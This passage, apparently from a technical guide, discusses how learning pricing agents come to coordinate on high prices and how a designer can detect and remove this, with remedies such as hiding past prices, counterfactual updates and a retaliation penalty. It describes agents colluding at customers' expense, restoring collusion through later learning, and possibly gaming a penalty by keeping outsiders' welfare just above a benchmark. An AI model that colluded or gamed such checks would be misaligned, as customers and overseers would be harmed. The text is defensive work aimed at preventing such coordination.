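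The best-response gain is 17 percent, meaning a seller could earn that much more by planning around its partner's reactions, so the threat of retaliation does not fully deter deviation. To test whether retaliation matters at all, the designer forces each seller to make a single price cut. If most cuts lose money, as they did in the audit, the partner's reaction discourages the deviation the agents try most often, but the agents have not found the more profitable plans. The designer then concludes that the arrangement is specific to the pair and that retaliation deters only some deviations.

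More training alone is a poor remedy, because in the audit it reduced the best-response gain but did not eliminate it. Targeting only retaliation may not be enough either, since CURB's penalty alone only partly lowered prices.

The designer can address both causes by removing past prices from what the agents see, so that they cannot react to a price cut, and by switching to counterfactual updates, so that they learn what undercutting would have earned. Xu and Zhao's theorem covers only markets where the cheaper seller serves everyone, but the step-by-step elimination of high prices that Bichler and colleagues use for the benchmark market should apply here too. The sellers should end up at one of the two grid prices on either side of 1.473, with an index between −0.01 and 0.07.

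The designer can use this prediction to check the remedy. If the index stays near 0.67 after the initial ratings have faded, something is wrong with the demand model or the code, because these agents cannot retaliate and cannot overlook the gain from undercutting. If the index falls as predicted, the designer rematches the agents and lets them learn for another 10,000 periods, which was long enough for the pre-trained Q-learners in Luo and colleagues' experiments to restore much of their coordination.

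If the sellers need to see each other's prices, for example to follow changes in demand, the designer can use CURB instead, starting at λ = 0.2. The best-response gain is especially useful after using CURB, because CURB may remove the retaliation without making the sellers compete. In that case, both sellers charge a high price and no longer react to each other, so the gain from undercutting is large.

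### When later learning restores coordination

Passing the frozen tests is weak evidence that an agent will stay safe if it continues to learn, since the agents that Calvano and colleagues rematched restored high prices as they kept learning. An agent that looks safe at deployment could therefore start to harm customers months later without any change to its code.

A remedy that acts only during training is especially vulnerable. Sivachandran and Paleja trained sellers under the two display rules and then evaluated them in the ordinary market. The profit gain averaged 0.07 after the simple rule and 0.04 after the dynamic one, so the sellers kept most of their competitive behaviour. But the experiment didn't test whether this lasts if sellers keep learning after the rule is removed. It's also unclear whether CURB's effect would last if an owner removed the penalty after training, and owners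 have a reason to remove it if they expect their rivals to.

The safest option is to deploy frozen agents and repeat the tests before every update. Where demand or costs change too quickly for that, the designer can let the agents keep learning but leave the counterfactual updates and any penalty in place. The designer then needs to continuously compare outsiders' welfare with a benchmark and recalculate that benchmark when costs change. With an outdated benchmark, the designer could mistake a rise in costs for coordination or miss coordination when costs fall.

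### When varied partners teach a habit that transfers

The low index after rematching is good for customers, but training agents with varied partners could raise it. An agent that trains with many partners can't rely on the peculiarities of one, so it has to learn something that works with all of them, and that could be a general way of keeping prices high.

Agents that Eschenbaum and colleagues trained on their own past prices could keep prices high after a change of partner. This shows only that such habits are possible, because the agents didn't train with varied partners. Luo and colleagues' language models provide closer evidence, since the variants that coordinated best had seen records of play with cooperative partners.

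Suppose that training with ten partners lowers the price index within the group from 0.67 to 0.40 but raises it with strangers from 0.13 to 0.38. Customers who buy from newly matched sellers now lose about 0.158 per period instead of 0.055, nearly three times as much. A designer who looks only at training results will miss this increase and think that the change has worked.

For this reason, the test partners must differ from the training partners in more than their random seed. Some should use different algorithms or have different costs. The training group also needs partners that persistently undercut, so that an agent loses profit if it charges a high price in the hope of cooperation. If the index with strangers rises as the group grows, the designer should go back to fewer partners and rely on the other steps.

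### When the remedy destroys harmless cooperation

Self-interested agents can often keep cooperating only by punishing defection, and most of the procedure's remedies make punishment harder, whether or not the cooperation hurts anyone. In the shared-pool game with g = 1.8, two agents that play win-stay-lose-shift earn 3.60 each by contributing, and no outsider loses anything. A designer who hides past actions or penalises retaliation strongly enough could reduce each agent's earnings to 2.00.

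Sivachandran and Paleja point out that the designer decides which actions count as defection, and so can use CURB to target only the coordination that harms third parties. This works if harmful and harmless cooperation use different actions, such as fixing prices and sharing delivery routes. It is less helpful when the same action can be harmful or harmless.

For example, in the benchmark market, the most profitable one-period reply to a price of 1.93 is about 1.66, and the best reply to 1.66 is about 1.55. A seller that always makes the best reply to its rival's last price therefore charges less after the rival cuts its price. This benefits customers, but CURB measures the same distance as it would for retaliation. CURB's filter against false alarms does not exclude this case, because it checks that the seller charges less after a cut, which is also true of competitive matching. The problem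 does not arise if both sellers stay at the competitive price, as they did in the experiments. In a market where costs keep changing, the penalty could discourage sellers from following each other's prices down.

One solution would be to apply the penalty only while outsiders' welfare is below the benchmark from step 1. Agents in the shared-pool game would then never incur it, and neither would sellers whose price cuts had already restored customers' welfare to the competitive level. No experiment has tested this version, and it could give agents a reason to keep outsiders' welfare just above the benchmark. The designer should therefore also run the procedure on a cooperative task with no outsiders, and count any reward the agents lose there as a drawback of the remedy.
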